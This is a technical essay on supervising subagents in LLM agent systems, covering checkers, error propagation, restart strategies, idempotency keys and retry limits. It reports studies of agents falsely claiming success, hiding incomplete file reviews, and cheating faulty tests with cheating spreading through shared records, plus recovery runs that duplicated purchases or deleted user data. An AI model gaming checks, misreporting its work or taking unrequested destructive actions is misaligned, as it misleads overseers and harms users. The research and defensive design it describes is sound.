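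The lightweight detector also needs examples from the kind of work it will monitor. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, it did much worse. Using 50–100 labelled examples of each outcome recovered most of the loss. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the detector's classification in roughly 20–25% of cases.

### Why a checker may share the worker's error

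A second model doesn't necessarily provide an independent opinion. Suppose a subagent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a checker overlooks 20% of errors in general. If the two were independent, 2% of tasks would contain an undetected error. But the relevant number is how often the checker overlooks the errors that this particular subagent makes:

```
P(undetected error) = P(worker is wrong) × P(checker misses it | worker is wrong)
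```

If the subagent and its checker run on the same model, they may misread the same ambiguous instruction or lack the same piece of knowledge. If the subagent's error rate is 10% and the checker misses 60% of those errors for this reason, the rate of undetected errors is 6%, three times the estimate of 2%.

SupervisorAgent has this weakness, because in most of its tests the workers and the supervisor used the same model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, notes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence. It also warns that if developers train and evaluate agents with signals that rest on the same assumptions about progress, the evaluation may not reveal what the training got wrong.

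An example from Smyth and colleagues suggests how a checker can overlook an error that it has read. They gave a model a flawed mathematical proof in a file and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step correctly without mentioning the change, then certified the proof. It may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the version in the file. A second copy of the model could easily do the same.

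Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Advani tested five models from several developers as judges of whether an agent had succeeded. Each judge was scored on how often it found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. None scored above 0.64, while the small word-based program scored about 0.83. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, and giving them the full task specification didn't solve the problem. These were older models, and Yang and colleagues' results suggest that newer ones can do better, at least when they compare each claim with the record.

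It therefore seems more important to give the checker different evidence than a different model. A checker that runs the code or queries the database can catch an error even if it shares the worker's blind spots. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) applies a similar idea to scoring false statements. It combines a rule-based comparison with reference material and a model's judgement, and gives the comparison more weight when the reference material is reliable:

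```
score = w × rule-based score + (1 − w) × model's score
```

### How errors reach the final answer

An undetected error may disappear as results pass up the tree, or it may reach the final answer. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) lists weak verification as one of the main types of failure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that errors grew much more among independent agents than under a central coordinator.

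In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of an error each agent passes on. They run the same question twice, once normally and once with an error added, and compare the two runs at each agent's input and output. They then combine the estimates along every route to the final answer.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose a verifier's report contains an error of size 1. The authentication reviewer's summary retains 60% of that error, and the root agent's answer retains half of the error in the summary. The error in the final answer is 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the error also reaches the root agent by another route, the amounts from the two routes are added together. The full model tracks four kinds of error separately, since one kind can turn into another.

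Yu and colleagues tested six arrangements of agents, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies, with three Qwen models. They predicted how the test conditions would rank by sensitivity to errors. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the final effect directly. They also used the estimates to choose which agent should receive retrieved documents. This raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the documents and how much from choosing the right agent. A harness could use similar measurements to decide where a resource-intensive check would prevent the most damage, but these tests used question answering, not long programming tasks.

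Even a correct message can affect the next agent's chance of making a mistake. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore estimates the effect of a correct sender and an incorrect sender separately, then weights each by its probability. Across three arrangements of agents, this generally predicted errors better than looking only at the agent that received the message. When the agents worked in sequence, carrying the estimates forward from one agent to the next improved the predictions further.

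The most direct evidence on delegation comes from a controlled experiment in which Smyth and colleagues ran six models on the same file reviews, 600 times with subagents required and 600 times with them forbidden.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
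| Incomplete reviews that hid the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, and the share of all runs that misled the user fell from about 46% to 30%. But when a review was incomplete, the final report was less likely to say so. This effect was clear for the Claude models, while the GPT models failed to disclose the gap in nearly every incomplete review, with or without delegation.

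One possible reason is that the parent sees only its subagents' summaries, so it doesn't know what they skipped. Smyth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A harness that compares each subagent's report with its transcript before the parent reads it would catch some of these gaps while the subagent can still finish the work.

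## Restarting a subagent: from what state, and with which others

When a harness detects that a subagent has failed, it has to decide whether to run it again, what information about the failed attempt to give the new one, and which other subagents to restart. OTP programmers decide in advance whether a process should be restarted and which others should restart with it. They rarely have to decide what to carry over from the failed attempt, because a restarted process just runs its start function again.

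### OTP's two choices

Every child in OTP has a restart type. According to Erlang's manual, a `permanent` child restarts whenever it ends, and a `transient` child restarts only if it ends abnormally. A `temporary` child never restarts, even if the supervisor stopped it because a sibling failed.

The default, `permanent`, would be wrong for most subagents because a reviewer that had finished its report would start the review again. It suits an agent that watches an inbox and should always be available. The authentication reviewer should be `transient`, because it has one job to finish. A subagent that emails customers about a release is safest as `temporary`, because a second run might email them twice.

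Restarting a `transient` child correctly depends on a reliable definition of "abnormal". A subagent that falsely reports success still exits normally, so the harness has to treat a failed check of its work as an abnormal exit.

The second choice is the restart strategy, which belongs to the supervisor and covers all its children.

| Strategy | Which children restart | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
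| `one_for_one` | Only the failed child | The API reviewer crashes while the others review separate modules |
| `rest_for_one` | The failed child and those started after it | A planner's plan turns out to be wrong after a coder and a tester have started using it |
| `one_for_all` | All of them | Three subagents edit the same files, and one leaves them in a broken state |

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-lived agents that runs on OTP, so its agents have actual OTP restart types. A central agent delegates to seven specialists, each with a default turn limit.

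| Agent | Work | Turn limit | Restart type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Breaks down plans, identifies risks | 5 | permanent |
| Project manager | Tracks tasks and obstacles | 8 | permanent |
| Researcher | Searches the web, records sources | 8 | permanent |
| Coder | Runs code in containers | 10 | permanent |
| Writer | Drafts and edits text | 6 | permanent |
| Comms | Sends and receives email | 6 | permanent |
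| Observer | Investigates past activity | 6 | transient |

The email agent can be permanent because restarting a process is different from repeating its job. If the agent crashes after sending a message, restarting it to take new work does no harm, but giving it the same job again might send a second message. A harness for agents therefore needs one rule for restarting the process and another for handling the unfinished task.

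Brady ran Springdrift for 23 days, and it was in use on 19 of them. Supervision handled 714 model timeouts, about 38 per day of use, and several subagent crashes without anyone stepping in. This was one installation with one operator and no unsupervised version for comparison. The run shows that OTP can keep agents running through frequent faults, but it does not show how often the interrupted work produced correct results.

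### What the new attempt should know

A failed attempt leaves behind a conversation, an error and perhaps some good work. The harness can start the next attempt from any of four states.

| Starting point | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context with the original task | The task as the parent wrote it | Everything the first attempt learned, including why it failed |
| Fresh context plus evidence of the error | The task and a short account of what went wrong | Useful findings from the first attempt |
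| Last accepted checkpoint | Work that has passed a check | Work done since then, and most of the reasoning behind the accepted part |
| Full old conversation | Everything, including the mistakes | Room in the context window |

Suppose the database reviewer reads 40 files and finds three real defects, then misreads a script and draws several wrong conclusions from it. If its replacement gets only the original task, it has to read all 40 files again and may misread the same script. Adding a note about the misreading makes a repeat of the mistake less likely. Restarting from a checkpoint preserves the three findings, provided something checked them before the mistake. Passing on the full conversation saves the most work, but also passes on the wrong conclusions in the model's own words.

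Zhu (2026), in *Fluid Structure, Rigid Record*, combines two of these options. The replacement agent loads the last accepted checkpoint, receives evidence of the error from outside the failed agent, and gets a narrower task. Zhu argues for discarding the old conversation because models are unreliable at correcting themselves without outside feedback. The design is a prototype with small-sample tests, and Zhu makes no broad claim about its performance.

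### Fresh starts compared with continuing

Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, compared several kinds of recovery directly. They gave the model Qwen3 30B 30 tasks that it could normally complete, such as managing files or booking travel with simulated tools. They interrupted each task with one temporary fault, then had the agent recover in one of four ways:

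- Restart began the task again and reset the tools' data.
- Rollback returned the conversation and the tools to the start of the interrupted turn, meaning the work on the user's latest request.
- Resume kept the conversation and added an error notice.
- Grounded resume also told the agent the actual state of the tools.

The table shows the results for a tool error late in the task. The last column is the total energy used by all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of correct results.

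| Recovery | Correct | Energy per run | Energy per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 28 of 30 | 1,711 J | 1,833 J |
| Rollback | 27 of 30 | 1,295 J | 1,439 J |
| Grounded resume | 26 of 30 | 1,337 J | 1,543 J |
| Resume | 24 of 30 | 1,208 J | 1,510 J |

Restarting brought the success rate back to 84 of 90, its level without any fault. Thirty tasks are too few to establish the exact order, but after early faults, resuming succeeded less often than restarting in all three model families tested.

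Whether the extra successes justify repeating the work depends on how much work there is to repeat. Let E be the cost of a full run and S the amount already spent when the fault occurs. If resuming costs only the unfinished part, restarting is cheaper per correct result when:

```
(S + E) / P(success after restart)  <  E / P(success after resuming)
```

If a full run takes 100,000 tokens and the success rate is 90% after restarting and 80% after resuming, resuming uses 125,000 tokens per correct result. Restarting uses fewer only if S, the number of tokens used before the fault, is below 12,500, so the fault must come in the first eighth of the task. The measurements followed this pattern. Restarting used 22% less energy per correct result than resuming after early faults, but more after late ones.

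In these experiments the faults came from outside the model, so the old conversation was sound up to the interruption. There is more reason to discard the conversation when the model made the mistake, but the evidence for this is less clear.

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a mathematical argument for clearing the context. The first attempt succeeds with probability p₀, and each later attempt, with the failed one still in view, succeeds with a lower probability p₁:

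```
P(success within K attempts) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]
```

Yang fits this formula to figures from Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. The agent solved 76.1% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If every attempt had an independent 76.1% chance, it would have solved 98.6% within three. The formula matches the 81.2% result when p₁ is 11.3%.

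That match is weak evidence, because Yang chose p₁ to produce it. The model also assumes that a failed attempt in the context does harm, so a clean restart is bound to win. A simpler explanation is that the problems left after the first attempt are the hard ones. Yang's own comparison with another agent, USEagent, supports this. USEagent started each attempt with a clean context and solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt. If its attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% within five, but it solved only 49.5%.

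Other studies disagree about whether seeing an earlier mistake helps. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. But *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that after recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 57% of later errors overall. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, which would produce the same pattern.

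There is clearer evidence that any account of the error has to be true. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Koul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose earlier mistake was still in effect. With an unedited history, they recovered 50% of the time. Adding a truthful note beside the mistake raised this to 66%, while rewriting the history as if the agent had acted correctly lowered it to 44%. The note supplied the correct value, which a real harness may not know, so 66% is probably optimistic. The drop to 44% suggests a risk in having a model tidy up a failed conversation before the next attempt.

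Deleting the failed exchange altogether can also cause problems. In follow-up tests, *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) found that doing so could leave an agent unable to tell when to stop.

None of these experiments tests all four starting points on subagents' own mistakes. For a timeout or a server error, the results favour rolling back one turn if the harness can also restore the tools. If it can't, they favour resuming with an accurate account of the tools' state. For a mistake in the model's reasoning, Zhu's combination of a checkpoint, a fresh context and a truthful note seems the most promising.

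### What a restart cannot undo

Panigrahy and colleagues could reset their simulated tools. Outside a simulation, a subagent may have sent emails, changed files or placed orders before it failed, and restarting it does not undo those actions. A restarted process has this problem too, but it runs the same code again. A model generates its actions anew, so the second attempt can word the same email differently or place the same order under a new reference number.

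In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) searched recorded runs of AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, for cases where an agent's code failed partway through, after some of its changes had taken effect. The agent then usually rewrote the code and ran it again. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated the rate across all the runs at 25%. None of the 30 agents repaired the damage.

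Twenty of the harmful recoveries repeated an action, such as a purchase. Four deleted the user's data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that had items in it before the run. The other six made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Only 9 of the 200 cases in the full sample came from models released in 2026, so current agents may do better.

### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against repeats is an idempotency key, a label the caller attaches to a request. If the service receives another request with the same key, it returns the first result without repeating the action.

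Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services for billing, email, deployment and similar work. When a request had gone through but the reply was lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. When the original request was still on its way, checking found nothing, and the same models duplicated the action in 56% of cases.

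Checking can't fully solve this, because the agent, like the coordinator with the missing payment reply, can't tell a late request from one that will never arrive. When delays were long and unpredictable, waiting an hour before checking got the action done exactly once in 84% of cases and took 50 minutes on average. Using keys and a program that attached them automatically got it done exactly once in 94% of cases and took a minute and a half.

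Across the experiment, offering keys on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. When software between the model and the service automatically resent failed requests without keys, the share of tasks completed exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A supervisor should therefore not retry an action that changes something unless it has a key or is harmless to repeat. The agents' own reports are little help in finding duplicates, since the agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

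A key works only if the retry uses the same one. In Li's tests with delayed requests, agents reused the original key 432 times without duplicating the action. Twice an agent made up a new key, and both times it duplicated the action. A restart makes a new key more likely, because a subagent with a fresh context, or one restored to a point before the action, no longer has the original key. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent restored to a checkpoint from before a completed transfer made the transfer again under a new reference in all ten trials.

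Deriving the key from the content of the request avoids relying on the model's memory, but such a key would not catch a reworded email. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that these keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 bad recoveries. The keys would also have blocked necessary actions in 30 cases, for example when an agent had to put a product back in the cart after clearing it.

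It seems better for the harness to issue the key before the first attempt and store it outside the subagent. For a release announcement, it could create one key per customer, such as `release-12/announce/customer-17`, and attach it to the email the subagent writes. Li's simulated billing service, modeled on the payment company Stripe, returns an error when a key is reused with different details. An email service with the same rule would refuse a reworded second announcement. This works only for actions the harness can list in advance. For other actions, it can at least give the new attempt a log of what the old one did.

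### Isolated workspaces

Files are easier to handle than emails, because the harness can give each subagent its own copy. If the attempt succeeds, the harness merges the changes. If it fails, the harness discards the copy and makes a new one from the last accepted version. The harness can also keep the failed copy until someone has diagnosed the error, which uses only disk space.

The files and the conversation have to match. If the harness restores the files but resumes the full conversation, the subagent may act as if a bug is fixed when the restore has removed the fix. If the harness starts a fresh conversation but leaves the files as they were, the subagent may find half-finished changes and treat them as someone else's work. Rollback in the energy experiment restored both, which may be part of why it did well.

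An isolated workspace protects only what is inside it. A test that writes to a shared database changes that database even when it runs in an isolated workspace. To extend the protection, the subagent can prepare outside actions without performing them. For example, it would write the 50 customer emails to a file, and the harness would send them after checking the work. If the subagent crashed while writing the file, restarting it would not send any email twice. The harness would still need idempotency keys to avoid duplicates if it crashed while sending. This approach doesn't work when the subagent needs the result of one action to choose the next.

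### Compensating actions

When an action has to take effect immediately, the remaining option is to plan how to reverse it. Database researchers call this pattern a saga. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply it to agents by pairing every action T with a compensating action C. In their example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne. If the fourth booking fails, the system cancels the first three in reverse order:

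```
T1, T2, T3, T4 fails, C3, C2, C1
```

The system logs each action with its inputs, results and reasons, so another agent can carry out the cancellation if the original agent is gone. It also records the dependencies between actions, which lets it replan only the part of the trip that the failure affects.

Compensation rarely restores the original state exactly. Cancelling a flight may cost a fee, and an email can only be followed by a correction. A subagent that doesn't know exactly what its predecessor did may also cancel something that belonged to the user, like the agents that emptied existing shopping carts.

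In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone, using four planning problems. In one problem, friends had to collect each other from an airport and run errands before a wedding, and at 1:00 a traffic accident tripled travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver set off for the airport after 1:00, although under the original plan he had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 left its travel times unchanged.

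These failures illustrate why a new attempt needs a log of completed actions that it can't revise. They are weaker evidence of how well SagaLLM itself performs, because Chang and Geng present individual schedules without success rates. The problems also only required plans, so no compensating action had to cancel a real booking. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but GPT-o1's schedule also got everyone to the wedding on time.

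### Shared context is shared state

OTP programmers choose `one_for_all` when processes depend on one another so closely that none can sensibly continue if one fails. The programmer can work out these dependencies from the messages the processes exchange. Subagents also influence each other through anything they all read, such as a task list, shared notes or a record of finished work. If a subagent writes a faulty entry in one of these, restarting it leaves the fault in every other subagent that has read the entry.

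*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong this influence can be. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

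In the first experiments, which used gpt-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that could read each other's earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat afterwards only partly prevented copying. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record still cheated.

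In one further experiment, agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. In another experiment, a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, and the rates were 39% and 32%, so a fresh context removed most of the effect.

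Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, so the percentages won't apply directly to other systems.

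A supervisor should choose which subagents to restart based on what each has read. Suppose 12 coders share a record, and five of them read another coder's entry before the harness discovers that its author cheated. Restarting only the coder that cheated would be too little, and restarting all 12 would waste the work of the six that never saw the entry. The harness should check the five readers' work and give them fresh contexts before their next task, even if their current work passes.

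Zhu proposes a similar rule. An isolated worker restarts alone, and a worker whose output others have used restarts along with them. All workers restart only if they share state that can't be separated. Anything derived from a faulty result counts as unverified until it passes a check. This rule is like `rest_for_one`, except that it chooses which workers to restart from a record of which ones used the output, not from their start order. That makes sense because a model can start its subagents in any order.

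The supervisor also has to remove the faulty entry before the restart, or the new agents will read it too. Vaid didn't test removal, but the results for rejected cheats suggest that labelling the entry isn't enough. The supervisor can tell a restarted subagent that the test is faulty and that fitting code to it is forbidden, without showing it the code that did so. In teams where the record hadn't labelled the cheat as accepted, a chat message of this kind from an honest agent cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18.

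### The children of a restarted parent

Sometimes the agent that fails has subagents of its own. The equivalent in Erlang is a supervisor that fails and has to be restarted. According to Erlang's manual, the restarted supervisor starts every child its programmer listed, even those deleted while it was running, but not children that were added during that time.

In a delegation tree, almost every child is an addition of this kind, so it isn't in the parent's original instructions. If the authentication reviewer crashes and restarts with a fresh context, it has no record that one verifier has confirmed finding A and another is still working on finding B. It will probably start and pay for both again. It may also restart a subagent that it had cancelled for good reason before the crash.

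An OTP supervisor stops its children before it exits, but an agent's subagents may keep running as orphans after the agent exits. Their reports would then reach a parent that never requested them, or no one.

To prevent this, the harness can keep the list of children itself. It would record each subagent's task, grant, remaining budget, status and any result, and give the list to the restarted parent. Zhu's design goes further by keeping all work in task records outside any agent's conversation. If a worker disappears, its task returns to a shared board with a note of what happened, and another worker can take it.

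Finished results are the easiest to reuse, because the new parent can treat them as a checkpoint once they have passed a check. Running subagents are harder to reuse, because the new reviewer may describe the same two security holes differently, or find only one of them and a third that its predecessor missed. Matching the old verifiers to the new findings is the same problem as recognising a reworded email. It is straightforward if the harness gave each finding an identifier tied to a file and line when the first reviewer reported it. Otherwise, it is usually safer to stop the running verifiers, keep their partial output as evidence, and let the new parent decide what still needs checking.

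## How many restarts to allow

A supervisor often can't determine whether a fault is temporary or permanent. A restart limit sets how long the supervisor keeps trying. OTP counts restarts within a time window, which suits programs that crash in milliseconds but not agents that take ten minutes to fail.

### OTP's limit

An OTP supervisor limits restarts with two settings, which Erlang's manual calls MaxR (the restart intensity) and MaxT (the period in seconds). If more than MaxR restarts occur within the last MaxT seconds, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself, and the supervisor above it handles the failure. The default is one restart in five seconds, which the manual describes as safe for most systems but meant for programmers to adjust.

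MaxR sets how many quick restarts in a row the supervisor allows. MaxR divided by MaxT is the rate at which restarts can continue forever without exceeding the limit. The manual's examples show how a programmer can set one of these limits correctly and the other incorrectly.

| Setting | Rate that can continue forever | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in 1 second | 10 a second | Crash reports fill the logs until someone steps in |
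| 1 in 6 seconds | 1 every 6 seconds | The supervisor gives up at the second quick crash |
| 5 in 30 seconds | 1 every 6 seconds | Allows a burst, and leaves time to notice the problem |
| 5 in an hour | 1 every 12 minutes | A crash almost an hour after a burst counts as part of it |

The right rate also depends on whether anyone monitors the system. For an embedded system that nobody monitors, the manual suggests allowing at most one restart a minute before giving up. Where it matters more to keep trying, one or two a second may be acceptable.

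### Why the limit fails for slow agents

Suppose a child fails every t seconds. The first failure and the one that exceeds the limit are then MaxR × t seconds apart, so the supervisor gives up only if:

```
MaxR × t ≤ MaxT
```

By default, an OTP supervisor gives up only when failures come within five seconds of each other. A subagent that works for ten minutes before each failure never reaches that limit, so the supervisor will start it 144 times a day until someone notices. At $2 an attempt, that costs $288 a day.

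The period has to be at least 3 × 10 = 30 minutes to stop this subagent after three restarts. If some attempts take 12 minutes, the four failures could span 36 minutes, so the period has to be longer. It has to allow for the slowest attempt, plus any delay before each restart. With a 30-minute timeout on each attempt, allowing three restarts requires a period of at least 90 minutes.

With a period that long, the supervisor again adds up unrelated crashes, which is the problem in the table's last row. An OTP supervisor also counts the restarts of all its children together. If a brief outage at the model provider crashes 20 subagents at once, a limit of three restarts stops all 20, even though each has failed only once.

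For a subagent with one job to finish, it is simpler to limit the restarts per job to, say, three, whether they take a minute or a day. An agent that watches an inbox has no single job to finish, so it still needs a limit on restarts within a given period.

A per-task restart limit has a loophole in a delegation tree. When the harness refuses another restart, the parent model can reword the job and give it to a new subagent, which the harness would count as a new task. The harness can close most of this loophole by giving each task an identifier and requiring the parent to name the task that each new subagent is for. It should also store the restart count outside the parent, as with the remaining budget, so that a parent crash doesn't reset it.

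Resetting the attempt count is sometimes justified. If the parent finds that the instructions named the wrong file and corrects them, the earlier failures are little evidence of how the next attempt will go. The harness could allow three attempts per version of the instructions and two versions, for at most six attempts.

### What another attempt is worth

Suppose a share h of tasks fail on every attempt, and each attempt at the others succeeds with probability p. If the harness allows k attempts, then:

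```
share of tasks solved = (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − p)^k]

average attempts per task = h × k + (1 − h) × [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p
```

The table uses h = 20% and p = 60%. The second column gives the chance that the last permitted attempt succeeds, if the harness reaches it.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the last one succeeds | Tasks solved | Average attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 1.00 |
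| 2 | 37% | 67% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 23% | 75% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 12% | 78% | 2.10 |
| 5 | 6% | 79% | 2.32 |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 80% | 3.33 |

Raising the limit from three attempts to ten solves another 5% of tasks and increases the number of attempts by 80%. Most of the extra attempts go to tasks that can't succeed. With a limit of ten, these tasks account for 2.00 of the average 3.33 attempts per task.

The chance of success falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one of the impossible ones. That probability is 20% at the start, 61% after two failures and 80% after three. Another attempt is worth making if:

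```
P(next attempt succeeds) × value of a solved task > cost of an attempt
```

If an attempt costs $2 and a solved task is worth $20, another attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above 10%. The fourth attempt meets that threshold, but the fifth doesn't.

All this assumes that attempts at a solvable task are independent, so that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. The assumption is least plausible when the agent retries in the same conversation, where it can still see its failed attempts. Pan calls such a retry "a bet that the world changed" in *Your Agent Needs a Supervisor, Not a Retry Loop*. Attempts that start with a fresh context are closer to independent, but they still share the same model and instructions.

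The limited evidence on repeated attempts is consistent with some problems failing every time. The formula reproduces Yang's figures for USEagent (33.2% solved on the first attempt and 49.5% within five) if about half the problems always fail and the agent solves the others on two-thirds of attempts. In that case, three attempts would have solved 48%. For Verdent's agent, the formula puts the share of problems that always fail at 19%. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can match almost any two results, so the fit doesn't confirm the explanation.

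A different explanation can look the same for the first few attempts. Suppose no task is impossible, and the success rate per attempt is instead spread evenly across tasks, from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The share solved within k attempts is then k / (k + 1):

| Attempts allowed | Solved if 20% of tasks are impossible | Solved if success rates are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
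| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 91% |

A team that has only allowed three attempts can't tell from its success rates whether ten would help. To find out, it would have to run a sample of its own tasks ten times each. Whether more attempts help also depends on the kind of failure. In Smyth and colleagues' study, one restart was always enough for the missing file reviews.

### Restarting until the check passes

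More attempts also give wrong work more chances to get through. Suppose the harness checks each result, accepts every correct one, and mistakenly accepts 10% of the wrong ones. With the same 20% of impossible tasks and 60% success rate as before, the outcomes are:

| Attempts allowed | Correct result accepted | Wrong result accepted | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 5.2% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 10.2% | 18.3% |
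| 10 | 75.0% | 18.0% | 7.0% |

Across 1,000 tasks, raising the limit from three attempts to ten produces 35 more correct results and 78 more wrong ones. An impossible task can only end in a wrong result or no result, and there is a 65% chance that a wrong result passes the check within ten attempts.

The real figures may be better or worse. If the check always gives the same result for the same mistake, retrying won't get that mistake through. If the model is told why the check rejected its last attempt, it may find a way to satisfy the check without doing the work. Either way, a result that passed on the ninth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on the first, so the harness should record the number of attempts and include it with the result.

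### How limits multiply

Restart limits multiply across the levels of a supervision tree, so a modest limit at each level can allow many restarts overall. Erlang's manual gives the example of a top supervisor and one below it that each allow ten restarts. A child that keeps crashing will restart about 10 × 10 = 100 times before the top supervisor shuts down. The manual calls this "probably excessive" and suggests a limit of three at the top.

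The exact number of starts is slightly higher, because every component also has a first start. With r restarts at each of n levels, the child at the bottom can start this many times:

```
starts = (r + 1)^n
```

Suppose that in the code review the harness restarts the root agent up to three times, the root agent does the same for the authentication reviewer, and the reviewer does the same for a verifier. If the verifier depends on a service that is down, it can start 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times. The reviewer can start 16 times and the root agent four times, and each may repeat its work every time.

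The period over which restarts are counted also has to be longer at each higher level. If each verifier takes ten minutes to fail, the reviewer fails only after four verifiers have, which takes 40 minutes even if the reviewer's own work takes no time. The root agent fails after 160 minutes. To stop after three restarts, the three levels therefore need periods of at least 30, 120 and 480 minutes. With a 30-minute period at every level, only the lowest limit would ever be reached, and the root agent would keep replacing the reviewer indefinitely. Even with the right periods, the whole sequence takes 640 minutes, or almost 11 hours.

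The client library that sends requests to a service may add retries of its own. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard client libraries for Amazon's cloud services make up to three attempts at each request by default. The program using the library receives only a success or the final error. In the example, if 64 verifiers each made one request to the broken service, the service would receive 192 requests. A programmer can turn these retries off by setting the maximum number of attempts to one.

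Retries that multiply across layers can also keep a service down, which engineers call a retry storm. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a request that passes through five layers of services to a database, with three tries at each layer. If the database starts to fail under load, the retries can multiply that load by 243 (3⁵), so the database may never recover.

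Amazon's remedy is to retry at only one layer. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* lists retrying at several layers as a common mistake. An older version, from 2022, suggests that services lower in the stack retry at most once and leave any other retries to services higher up.

For agents, retrying high in the tree is usually the wrong choice. The Amazon Builders' Library warns that a retry at the top can waste the work of the layers below, even for requests that take little work to repeat. If a model call fails an hour into a subagent's work, repeating the call takes a few seconds, while restarting the subagent may lose the whole hour's work. It therefore makes sense to retry a failed request where it happened, and a failed task one level up.

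The levels above can then have much lower limits. With three restarts for the verifier, one for the reviewer and none for the root agent, the verifier can start at most 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 times instead of 64. Each error report should also list the attempts already made. Otherwise, a parent model that receives only "service unavailable" may try again even though the level below has already tried four times.

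### Backoff and jitter

An OTP supervisor restarts a crashed child immediately. If a subagent crashes because its model provider is having a ten-minute outage, immediate restarts will use up a limit of three within seconds. With delays of 1, 4 and 16 minutes, the third restart would come 21 minutes after the first failure, when the outage is over, and would succeed.

Increasing the delay after each failure is called exponential backoff. The updated AWS client libraries, whose new behaviour programmers still have to switch on, calculate it as follows:

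```
delay = random(0, 1) × min(20 seconds, base × 2^retry)
```

The retry number starts at 0. The base is 50 milliseconds after a server error or a lost connection, and one second after the service rejects a request for exceeding a rate limit. With the default of two retries, the first delay after a rate limit averages 0.5 seconds and is at most 1 second, and the second averages 1 second and is at most 2 seconds. These retries cover brief interruptions, so a supervisor needs delays of minutes to outlast a longer one.

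The random factor is called jitter. Without it, 20 subagents that hit a rate limit together would all wait the same time and hit it together again. In an example from AWS, 1,000 clients receive an error at the same moment, and jitter spreads their first retries over the whole delay, so the service gets a steady flow of requests. A harness should add jitter to restarts too, because a new subagent typically makes a burst of model calls as it reads its instructions and files.

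Delays don't help with a persistent fault. The AWS libraries return errors such as "access denied" to the program without retrying. But it can be hard to tell whether a fault is persistent. The Amazon Builders' Library notes that a request that fails because a record doesn't exist may succeed a moment later, once the record has spread to every server. One retry after a short delay takes little time and can show whether the fault was temporary.

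### Shared retry limits and circuit breakers

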